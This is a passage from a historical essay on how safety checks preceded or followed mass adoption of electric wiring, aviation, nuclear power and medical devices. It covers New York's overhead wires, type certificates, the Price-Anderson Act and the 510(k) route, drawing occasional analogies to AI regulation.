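Hanging wires on poles was much cheaper than burying them in trenches, and competing companies rarely shared poles. By 1886 New York had more than 1,500 arc lights. Their wires hung among telegraph, telephone, fire alarm and stock ticker wires, and they often snapped in wind or ice.

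In 1884 the state legislature had already ordered New York and other large cities to put all such wires underground by November 1885. Nobody could meet that deadline, so a second law in 1885 set up a commission to plan underground conduits, and a third in 1887 created a Board of Electrical Control. According to CUNY's account, businessmen such as Jay Gould of Western Union, the telegraph company, won injunctions whenever the city tried to make companies bury their wires. In April 1889 a federal court upheld the laws of 1884 and 1885 in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*.

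People died during these delays. In April 1888 a 15-year-old pedlar named Streiffer was killed when he grabbed a dangling wire on East Broadway. *Invisible but Essential*, Mandelstam's teaching guide to the city's electrification, reprints a bitter New-York Daily Tribune editorial whose writer thought it "almost a pity that it wasn't a millionaire" who had died, since that might have brought the wires underground.

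On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, climbed a pole above a Manhattan street to untangle some telegraph wires. According to Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024), he wore no rubber gloves or boots because telegraph wires carried a low voltage. But one of the wires had blown against a high-voltage street-lighting line a few blocks away. He slipped, grabbed a wire and died in front of a lunchtime crowd, and more than an hour passed before anyone took his body down.

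The crackdown began two days before Feeks died, although writers often treat his death as its cause. On 9 October, after other deadly accidents, the Board of Electrical Control told the lighting companies to stop using overhead wires until its expert had certified them as safe. The day after Feeks died, the mayor ordered the removal of badly insulated lines. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) recounts that two of the companies stopped service on 14 October, leaving more than a thousand lights out.

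The companies won an injunction that stopped the city from removing wires without first giving them notice and time for repairs. They said the Board had refused them permits to fix the insulation. The city had also not built enough conduits for their lines. The appeal court lifted the injunction. In *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, Presiding Justice Van Brunt wrote that the companies could have gone to court to obtain any permit the Board wrongly withheld, but had not tried. He also wrote that a wire that might kill a passer-by was a public nuisance, which the city could remove without warning. Workers then cut down miles of wire.

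For street lines, the law came five years before the famous accident. The deaths of Feeks and others in 1889 made the law politically possible to enforce, but the New York Tribune was still covering the fight in January 1891, in *Against Putting Up Poles Again*. By Mandelstam's account, many lines stayed above ground for decades.

### Edison's campaign against his rivals

Edison's company sold direct current, which flows one way, while several of his rivals sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current to send it long distances, then lower it again near the customer. Delivering the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, which loses a hundredth as much energy as heat in the same wire. Companies could therefore use thin copper wires and build their power stations on cheap land far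 from their customers.

After Feeks's death, Edison argued in his article that high voltage was an unnecessary danger. He cited a record of nearly a hundred deaths and said he wanted to ban alternating current altogether. For direct current he proposed a limit of 600 or 700 volts, well above anything his own network used. He also proposed that inspectors enforce the limits, as in New York's boiler inspection system, though he admitted he did not know that system well.

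Edison opposed burying high-voltage lines. He wrote that no known insulation would hold such currents for long, so burial would only move the deaths to manholes, houses and shops. His concern was reasonable given the insulation of the time. But his own mains already ran underground at low voltage, so a limit on voltage would have cost him almost nothing and ruined his competitors.

The deaths were also weaker evidence against alternating current than he implied. Many of the dangerous lines fed arc lamps. Edison himself wrote that nearly all the generators used for arc lighting produced unsteady direct current, although Jonnes says New York's arc lights ran on alternating current. If Edison was right, a ban on alternating current would have left many deadly wires in place. Both systems used high voltage and had poor insulation.

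Edison also used the newspapers. In November 1889 an associate sent him copies of city resolutions on the lighting companies' rights, along with a letter from Jacob Hobart Herrick. Edison wrote on the letter that the United States Illuminating Company had no right to overhead wires at all, and asked whether the Evening Post could "bring out this point". A month later the Tribune quoted him as warning that "a doorknob, a railing, a gas fixture" might kill at any moment. The warning shifted attention from danger in the street to danger in the home, where he sold his own supposedly harmless current.

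The gas companies also stood to gain, because New York returned to gas when the arc lights went out. Later writers say the companies deliberately encouraged the panic, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence about Edison, whose article and notes survive.

### From competing codes to approved fittings

By 1890 American insurers and electric companies wanted one set of wiring rules. They agreed on a joint code in 1891, but the committee behind it never met again, and the insurers revised the rules without the electric companies. In 1893 a group of insurance inspectors published its own national code. Earley writes that by 1896 the country had five incompatible codes.

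In March of that year, 23 people met in New York to merge them. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules show that the electric companies had a commercial reason to take part. C. H. Wilmerding, president of their trade association, complained that power companies often had to throw out large stocks of material because inspectors no longer accepted it. The organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and the National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. The code had no legal force of its own, but insurers used it and many cities later wrote it into law. It also dealt with the hazard that had killed Feeks, by forbidding companies to hang telegraph wires on the same crossarm as electric light or power wires.

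Electricians could not learn from an installation code whether a particular socket or switch was any good. William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, began working on this problem after the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where a display of more than 100,000 bulbs repeatedly set fire to its jute facade. In 1894, with money from fire insurers, he started the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. By 1899 a supplement to the Code from the National Board of Fire Underwriters listed approved fittings, so electricians could see in advance what an inspector would pass. Unlisted fittings were not to be used.

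*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to insurers, because they paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it might hurt, so they want honest tests. His reasoning also helps explain New York's street lines, which could hurt linemen and pedlars who were not the lighting company's customers.

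### Wiring rules and household adoption

For most of this period few homes had electricity. Dini writes that at first only the wealthiest families could get it, but by the turn of the century it was reaching more homes. Mandelstam writes that New York's network neared completion in the late 1930s, when most of the city's residents could switch on a light at home. The share of American homes with electricity therefore reached half between those dates, probably in the 1920s. By then the New York underwriters' rules were about forty years old and the National Electrical Code nearly thirty.

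| | Wiring in American buildings | Overhead lines in New York |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | By January 1881 | 1880 |
| First working protection | Insulated wire by 1881, fuses soon after | Underground mains, 1882 |
| First independent check | Insurers' inspections, from 1881 | City board, from 1887 |
| First binding requirement | Insurers' rules, 1881 | State burial law, 1884; enforced from 1889 |
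| First widely known incident | Fires, by May 1881 | Deaths, by April 1888 |
| Mass adoption | Probably the 1920s | Unclear; over 1,500 arc lights by 1886 |

Safety checks on household wiring began well before most homes had electricity. It is harder to say whether households would have refused electricity without the checks, because insurers began inspecting so early that there was never a long period of unchecked household sales to compare with. The first customers, factories and mills, installed electric light before any rules existed. But they were a small fraction of eventual users, and a mill owner could hire an electrician to watch over the equipment.

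The panic of 1889 comes closest to testing whether fear alone would stop people from adopting electricity. Some New Yorkers were so frightened that they threw out their telephones. Yet in an interview republished by Pocket, a writer whose book covers early electricity says the alarm did not last and people quickly embraced electric light as the better technology. Gas, the main alternative, was dangerous too.

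Some in the trade worried more about rules that were too strict. According to the minutes Earley quotes, one speaker at the 1896 meeting warned that high standards could make wiring so expensive that they would "stagnate the whole business". He said this had already happened in London, where he thought the Board of Trade, the government department in charge, had made its rules too conservative.

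## Aircraft and nuclear power stations

Air travel and nuclear power are the two strongest cases of assurance coming before a mass market. Federal inspectors were examining American aircraft by the end of 1926, a year in which fewer than 6,000 people travelled by airline. Private companies first gained the right to own reactors in 1954, and from the start they needed a federal licence to run one. Companies in both industries also asked Congress to act, whereas British boiler owners had fought regulation. Aviation companies wanted safety rules, among other things, and nuclear companies wanted a limit on what an accident could cost them.

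### Flying before federal rules

In the early 1920s an American could buy a surplus military aircraft for a few hundred dollars and sell rides in it without any federal licence or inspection. Time's *Dangerous Gypsies* reports accident figures for 1922 from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, a trade association. Established companies operated half of the country's 1,200 civilian aircraft and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Barnstormers, who toured the country selling rides, had 122 accidents, which injured 100.

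The trade association had an interest in making the barnstormers look bad, and its figures don't show how many hours each group flew. Still, flying time alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The established companies had repair shops, experienced pilots and a system of inspection, although no federal law required any of these. But families at county fairs had no easy way to tell which operators were careful.

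Carrying the mail was even more dangerous. Post Office pilots flew in open cockpits without radios or instruments. Of the first 40, three died in crashes in 1919 and nine more in 1920, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. USPS's *Airmail pilots faced dangerous conditions* (2016) counts 32 deaths between 1918 and 1927, while USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures* gives 34 among about 200 pilots, or roughly one in six.

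### What the industry wanted from Washington

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Industry leaders had urged him to, according to the FAA, which now regulates American aviation. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, writes that this was not quite accurate and describes manufacturers as suspicious of each other and often unable to agree.

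Safety rules were only part of what the airlines wanted. Downs lists their other troubles as public scepticism, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and no airports or marked routes. The Commerce Department and an engineering council blamed the slow growth of flying on its unclear legal status and the lack of a government policy to encourage it, in a joint report summarised in *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the airlines also could not afford to maintain the Post Office's air routes, so the Act gave that job to the government.

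A disaster also helped to bring about the Act, though it was a military one. In 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. Coolidge had him court-martialled and appointed a board of inquiry under the banker Dwight Morrow. The board recommended federal inspection of aircraft, licences for pilots and government navigation aids, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. Several aviation bills had already failed in Congress, so the demand for a law was older than the crash.

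### How a type certificate works

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer submits drawings, specifications and calculations to show that the aircraft can carry its loads and fly safely. It then tests parts on the ground, some of them until they break, and flies a prototype through a set programme. If the results meet the published requirements, the authority certifies the design.

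The authority also approves the factory's system for making accurate copies of the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer that wants to change the design later has to apply for approval.

French mining engineers had to test every boiler separately. With a type certificate, one thorough examination of a design can cover thousands of aircraft, but any fault the examiners miss will be in all of them.

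The American system began on a small scale. FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first federal aviation regulator, dates the first official inspection to 7 December 1926, when Ralph Lockwood tested a Stinson-Detroiter before its delivery to an airline. The first regulations followed on 31 December, and the government issued Type Certificate No. 1 under them to the Buhl Airster, an open three-seat biplane.

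Regulators also had to deal with aircraft already in use. Owners had until 1 May 1927 to apply for a licence, and those who applied in time could keep flying until July while they waited. The fine for failing to apply was $500. The rules covered only aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce. The U.S. Congress's *1926 Air Commerce Act* let other owners register if they wished, so a barnstormer who stayed within one state could still avoid federal inspection.

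### Did certification bring the passengers?

American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. By 1930 the number was over 400,000, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Passenger Air Service Begins with Airmail*. If fear had been keeping people from flying, we would expect this kind of growth once the government started certifying aircraft.

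However, Congress had also authorised contracts for private companies to carry the mail, through the Kelly Act of 1925. The contracts gave airlines a secure income while passengers were scarce. The historian van der Linden told The Saturday Evening Post's *Now Boarding* (2026) that Walter Brown, the postmaster general in 1930, stayed focused on the eventual goal of carrying passengers. A law passed that year gave Brown broad control over mail routes and payments, and most of the contracts went to three large airlines.

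Aircraft were improving as well. Manufacturers had lighter and more powerful engines, and airlines were using up the supply of old wartime planes. Then in May 1927 Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris, which set off a rush to invest in aviation. Investment in aviation stocks tripled between 1927 and 1929.

Lindbergh's flight, the mail contracts and compulsory certificates came too close together for their dates to separate their effects on air traffic. Lindbergh landed in Paris less than two months before the last unlicensed aircraft had to leave interstate service, and the mail contracts had begun the year before. *The 1931 Aircraft Year Book* (Aerospace Industries Association, 1931) reports that air traffic doubled or tripled again in 1930 despite the depression. Certificates had been compulsory for three years by then, so their introduction does not explain that jump, although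 growing trust in them may have contributed.

The comparison with Europe is also inconclusive. European airlines carried more passengers than American ones before 1926, which the Morrow board attributed to America's lack of airports and air routes. The United States still trailed Europe in scheduled service after the Act, according to *Air Transportation and Travel*. But European governments both certified aircraft and subsidised airlines, so Europe's lead could have come from either policy.

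Passengers had reasons besides fear to take the train. Trains were still the faster way to cross the country at the end of the 1920s. Aircraft cabins were so loud that people stuffed cotton in their ears, and a coast-to-coast flight could cost $400.

Certification probably helped, because it kept the worst aircraft off airline routes and gave cautious travellers some reassurance. The evidence that the mail payments helped is stronger, since few airlines could have survived on fares alone. About half of American adults had flown by the early 1970s, more than 40 years after the first type certificate, so the timing claim is true of air travel. The belief claim is also true, because many in the industry thought they needed federal rules. Nobody has shown that passengers would have stayed away without those rules.

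### The Comet, the Grand Canyon and the 737 MAX

The first federal rules were short, but the current ones have 460 sections and fill more than 3,600 pages (Parks, 2011, *The first regulations*). Much of that growth followed accidents. For example, some pilots forgot to lower the landing gear, and manufacturers added a warning system only after crashes had shown the need for one (Higgins, *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*).

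The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 with a British certificate of airworthiness. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the fuselage burst from a crack that had started at the corner of a window.

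De Havilland had tested for this kind of metal fatigue, and its test section had survived 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier tested the same section's strength at much higher pressure, which slightly stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in a new aircraft. The fatigue test result therefore misled the company. Regulators afterwards demanded much stronger evidence about fatigue, and designers began to build fuselages that would hold together even with one part cracked.

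On 30 June 1956, a TWA Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon in clear airspace outside the controlled routes, killing all 128 people on board. Faulty design did not cause the collision. Airlines had set up the first three traffic control centres in 1935, and the government took them over the next year, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. But away from the controlled routes, pilots still had to watch for other aircraft themselves. A controller knew that both airliners expected to cross the same line at the same height and time, but the rules did not require him to warn them.

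Congress responded by funding radar and passing the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which put civil and military air traffic under a single new agency. Type certificates could not have prevented the collision, because they covered each aircraft separately and the danger came from the number of aircraft in the sky.

By the 2010s airline accidents had become very rare. Since 1997 American airlines, unions and government agencies have shared safety data to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. But two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

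Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff assessing its safety did not know the full extent of the change.

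The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Delegation is practical because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could not afford to employ enough specialists to repeat all their work. But these employees' careers depended on a company that was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Brundage and colleagues warn against letting AI companies check "their own homework", and the MAX is an example of the danger. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

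### Reactor licences without reactor standards

Before 1954 the US government owned every American power reactor project. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build reactors if they had a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had the job of promoting the industry. As with new drugs, federal approval had to come before use. A company needed a permit to build the plant and then a licence to operate it. At each stage it submitted a report on what could go wrong and how the plant would limit the damage. AEC staff and an outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the report.

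Rogers McCullough, who chaired the panel of experts, told Congress in 1956 that there were no standards yet by which to judge reactors. He thought the good safety record could continue with careful design, skilful operation, adequate maintenance and "a good deal of luck". The AEC could also issue a building permit while safety questions remained, on condition that the company answer them before starting the reactor.

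In 1956, a group led by Detroit Edison applied to the AEC to build a breeder reactor, which makes at least as much fuel as it uses, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955. The panel wrote in June that it did not have enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC approved the building permit that summer anyway. The finished reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

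Nuclear power had premarket approval from the start, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sometimes gave its first approval before anyone had the safety evidence. It was counting on engineers to solve the remaining problems during construction.

### The 1957 accident study

In 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, asked the AEC how much damage a reactor accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage in a report, WASH-740, which the AEC sent to Congress in March 1957. WASH-740 assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case it considered, half of the radioactive material in the core escaped into the air. Depending on the weather, the accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

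The study could not determine how likely this was. Some experts refused to give a number. The others guessed that the yearly chance of a major release was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion for each reactor, a 10,000-fold range. The study warned that none of these estimates had any demonstrable basis in fact.

It nevertheless used the most pessimistic guess to estimate the danger to an average American, assuming 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths in each accident:

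(1 ÷ 100,000) × 100 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

Spread over the whole population, that gave each person about a 1 in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for a car accident.

Reactors were harder to insure than the same method suggests. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing $7 billion averages $70,000 a year, and insurers had just quoted $250,000 a year to cover only the first $60 million or so of damage at the Dresden plant near Chicago. But an insurer has to pay the whole claim when the accident happens. Ten plants paying Dresden's premium would have brought in $2.5 million a year, which would take 24 years to cover one claim of $60 million and 2,800 years to cover one of $7 billion. Insurers normally have thousands of similar customers and long records of past losses, but they had neither for reactors.

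### What the investors were waiting for

Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as a case in which utilities refused to invest until insurance limited their risk. That is broadly right, but private insurance was not enough. By May 1956 American insurers had formed three pools that together offered about $60 million to $65 million of cover for each plant. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. The insurers did not regard losses above their limit as their responsibility.

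The shortfall affected investors such as Consolidated Edison, New York's electric company. In 1955 its president, Hudson Searing, told Congress that the lack of insurance would not stop the company from building a reactor, because the risk was still years away. By March 1956 he had changed his mind, and said the company would build the reactor but not fuel it until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction. A year later Francis McCune of General Electric, which was building Dresden, told Congress that work there would stop unless it passed a liability law.

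These companies were asking for public money, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Congressman Chet Holifield said that after a great propaganda campaign for private nuclear power, they were now "putting their big toe in the water". Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, said in 1956 that companies had privately assured him a delay to the bill would not hold up their plans. He later explained that they were still investing because they expected the bill to pass. So the investors did wait, but many spent money on designs and construction first and planned to hold back only when the plant was ready to run.

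The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. Each large plant had to carry the $60 million of insurance that private companies would sell. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the law limited the total liability of the owner and its suppliers to the sum of the two, $560 million. A congressional staff member had suggested the $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion, not because of a calculation of risk.

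The investors went ahead even though the official evidence had become more alarming, so proof of safety cannot explain their decision. The AEC's highest estimate of the damage from an accident at a large plant rose from $900 million in June 1956 to $7 billion by March 1957. The Act covered only 8% of that, yet Dresden was supplying power by 1960 and Consolidated Edison's reactor by 1962. The investors were willing to proceed because an accident could no longer bankrupt the companies that built the reactors. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, likewise says that the cap on liability helped to encourage private investment.

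Assurance was still part of the arrangement. The insurance executives who advised the AEC had called strict safety standards and an expert review committee "absolutely necessary" if insurers were to cover reactors. Anderson also added clauses to the Act that made the safeguards panel permanent, required it to publish its reports and ordered a public hearing on every reactor. Insurers would cover the first $60 million only if there was a credible review, and they would not cover the rest even then.

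If damage exceeded the limit, victims would have had to rely on Congress to vote more money. Holifield, who voted against the bill in committee, argued that it would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety. Economists call this moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when somebody else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), which proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance for some AI developers, argues that insurers can more than offset moral hazard if they supervise their customers closely enough. Under Price-Anderson, private insurers had a reason to guard against accidents causing up to $60 million in damage. For larger accidents, the AEC did the supervising, while also trying to make the industry grow.

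The law later shifted the cost from taxpayers to the industry. The 2025 figures below come from the NRC and the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Who pays after an accident | 1957 | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $125 million | $500 million per site |
| Government | $500 million | $435 million | None |
| All owners of large reactors | None | None | Up to about $158 million per reactor |
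| Total available | $560 million | $560 million | Over $16 billion |

Today the owners of all large reactors share the cost of an accident at any one of them, so each owner has a financial interest in how carefully the others operate.

Nuclear power itself might not have stalled without the Act. At the time, Holifield and Senator Albert Gore wanted the government to build its own reactors, and the House came within 12 votes of keeping their bill alive in July 1956. Private investors needed the cap on liability, but the government could have built and owned reactors without needing to buy insurance.

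### Three Mile Island and the fall in orders

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

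The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed weaknesses in operator training and control room layout that reviews of reactor designs had largely missed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped granting new operating licences for nearly a year. It then required better training, clearer instruments and emergency plans for the surrounding area. The utilities set up their own institute to inspect each other's plants, since another accident anywhere could close them all. Dozens of reactors were already under construction, and their owners had to pay to modify them.

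By then, the order in which these events happened was quite different from that of boilers or electricity.

| | US airline travel | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1914 | 1955 |
| First working protection | Lit mail routes, by 1925 | Control rods and containment, before first sale |
| First independent check | Federal inspectors, by December 1926 | Government safety panel, before first sale |
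| First binding requirement | Federal rules, December 1926 | Federal licensing law, 1954 |
| First widely known serious incident | Fatal crash, 1908 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Mass adoption | Early 1970s, when half of adults had flown | Mid-1970s, when half of the eventual reactors were running |

The 1908 crash happened before the first airline existed, and the nuclear column leaves out accidents at experimental and military reactors. Even so, nuclear power comes closer than any technology so far to the order that security-first writers describe.

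New orders for American nuclear reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, which writers often blame for ending the industry's growth. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only a handful a year from 1975 to 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a project that took a decade to build. Stricter safety and environmental rules had also been adding to costs since the early 1970s. Three Mile Island made these problems worse, and utilities placed no new orders for about 30 years. The Price-Anderson cap stayed in force throughout, but it protected owners only against the cost of an accident, and by the late 1970s they were more worried about how much the plants cost to build.

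## Medical devices

From 1938, American law required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Makers of medical devices such as heart valves and pacemakers had no such general duty until 1976. Even then, Congress let most new devices onto the market because they resembled something already on sale.

### Why drugs came first

In the elixir that caused the deaths of 1937, the Massengill Company of Tennessee had dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a sweet but poisonous solvent. No law required the company to test the mixture first. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send evidence of a drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They could then sell the drug unless the agency objected within a fixed period.

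That check later kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off general sale in the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better safety evidence until doctors abroad discovered the harm. Congress tightened the law anyway in 1962, requiring companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked and requiring the FDA to approve it before sale.

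President Kennedy had also sent Congress a bill to put devices under much the same system. Congress was in a hurry to respond to thalidomide, so it passed only the drug bill. It said it would deal with devices the following year, but took 14 years to do so. Peter Barton Hutt, a former FDA chief counsel, recounts this history in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010).

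### Devices before 1976

Until then the FDA could generally act against a device only after it was on sale, and had to prove its case in court. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) describes the Relaxicisor, a slimming machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles. Hundreds of thousands of people bought one. The FDA spent five years and about half a million dollars getting it off the market.

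In 1969 President Nixon ordered a study of the problem, led by Theodore Cooper, director of the national heart institute. His committee searched the scientific literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal.

| Device | Deaths | Other injuries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heart valves | 512 | 300 |
| Pacemakers | 89 | 186 |
| Intrauterine contraceptive devices (IUDs) | 10 | 8,000 |

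The table shows that devices were in wide enough use to injure thousands of people before any general review existed. It doesn't show which device was most dangerous, because the committee did not report how many people used each one. Many heart valve patients would have died without a valve.

Cooper's committee recommended in September 1970 that the riskiest devices need approval before sale. Four months later the drug company A. H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a plastic IUD, without such approval. Mintz, a Washington Post reporter, writes in *At Any Cost* that Robins distributed 4.5 million of them in 80 countries. Doctors implanted about 2.2 million in American women.

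Researchers concluded that the string attached to the Dalkon Shield, an IUD, carried bacteria into the uterus, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). At least 18 women died. CDC's *Elevated Risk of Pelvic Inflammatory Disease among Women Using the Dalkon Shield* reports that the risk of pelvic infection was 8.3 times as high for Shield users as for women who used no contraception, and 1.9 times as high for users of the Copper-7, another IUD.

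The FDA had classed IUDs containing copper or drugs as drugs, so their makers needed approval before sale, but the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a plain plastic IUD, did not. Other plain plastic IUDs were also sold without approval but were much safer than the Shield, so the lack of approval does not by itself explain the Shield's higher risk. Without a required review, though, nobody outside the company was responsible for catching a bad design before women used it.

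Robins stopped selling the Shield in mid-1974. The company did not advise doctors to remove the device from all remaining users until September 1980, according to the 1989 appeals court opinion *In Re A.H. Robins Company, Incorporated, Debtor*.

The device law was proposed before the Dalkon Shield existed, although writers often treat the Shield as the disaster that produced it. The Shield did help the law to pass. At hearings in 1973, all the witnesses agreed that some kind of device law was necessary, including an industry panel led by a Johnson & Johnson executive. Dental manufacturers wanted an exemption because they thought the cost of review would hold back improvements to low-risk products. The Senate passed a version of the law in February 1974, while the Shield was still on sale, but the bill then stalled in the House.

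Joel Noble, a witness who ran a research institute on emergency care, ranked operator error first among the causes of harm from devices, followed by poor maintenance and then faulty design and manufacture. If he was right, premarket approval could prevent only some of the injuries that Cooper had counted.

### How the 1976 system works

President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976. They set up a system that still governs most American devices:

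1. The FDA, advised by panels of experts, puts each type of device into one of three classes. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, whose makers must register and follow basic rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices must also meet extra requirements, originally performance standards. Class III covers the riskiest devices, such as those that keep a patient alive.
2. The maker of a new device looks for a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market.
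3. If the new device has the same purpose and is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, the FDA clears it for sale. The technology may differ, provided that it raises no new kind of safety question and the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective. This route is called 510(k), after a clause in the Act.
4. A new device without a predicate goes into Class III by default. Its maker must then apply for full premarket approval, with scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, unless the FDA agrees to put it in a lower class. The evidence usually includes clinical trials.

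The 510(k) route is much cheaper and quicker than full approval, and usually requires no clinical data, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). Some simple devices don't even need a 510(k).

Congress created this route largely because many devices were already in use. An FDA survey had found about 8,000 on sale. Britain had found it hard to regulate boilers for the same reason. Hutt, who helped draft the law, said that earlier attempts to review existing products had gone badly. In 1958 Congress gave makers of food additives three years to get approval, then had to pass two more laws to extend the deadline. After 1962 the FDA had to review 8,000 applications for drugs already on the market, and 20 products were still unresolved 48 years later.

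So the drafters let existing devices stay on sale and set no deadline for the FDA to review them. They also let companies with new but similar devices use the cheaper 510(k) route, since otherwise the older companies would have had the market to themselves. Hutt said that the 510(k) was originally only a report to tell the FDA what was on the market. Until the law changed in 1990, a manufacturer could submit the report and start selling. The drafters expected the FDA to apply a stricter standard of equivalence over time.

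### A chain of hip implants

The FDA can clear a new device as equivalent to a predicate that it cleared as equivalent to an even older device. Small differences can add up along such a chain. If reviewers accept ten new models in a row, each performing 5% worse than its predicate, the tenth performs at 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original's level, even though each comparison was reasonable.

Something similar happened with the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. It had a large metal ball that turned inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its predicates, and their predicates, through 95 devices. The chain ended with metal hips from before 1976, including designs that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

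The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. The law allowed this even though metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, because the FDA had never set a date by which makers of these older types had to apply for full approval. The metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Data from a British registry of joint replacements showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related implant in August 2010, after surgeons had put them into about 93,000 people worldwide. The FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

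Moving a device to a lower class can let new models reach the market without clinical trials, as a chain of predicates can. BioSpace's *The Murky World of FDA Data* describes annuloplasty rings, which surgeons use to reinforce leaking heart valves. In 1997 a trade association asked the FDA to move the rings out of Class III, citing only 465 problem reports between 1991 and 1995. The FDA agreed in 2001, and manufacturers could then sell new models without clinical trials. A later five-year period produced about 3,400 reports. Wider use and better reporting may explain much of the increase, but narrower use and poorer reporting also made the low early count weak evidence of safety. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) notes that manufacturers had to report problems from 1984, while hospitals at first did not have to and rarely did.

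### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in 1982. Most of what is known about its failures comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Clark Turner and Nancy Leveson.

The machine could treat a patient with an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target that a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

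On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam if the turntable was in the wrong position. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, reusing some code from its older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

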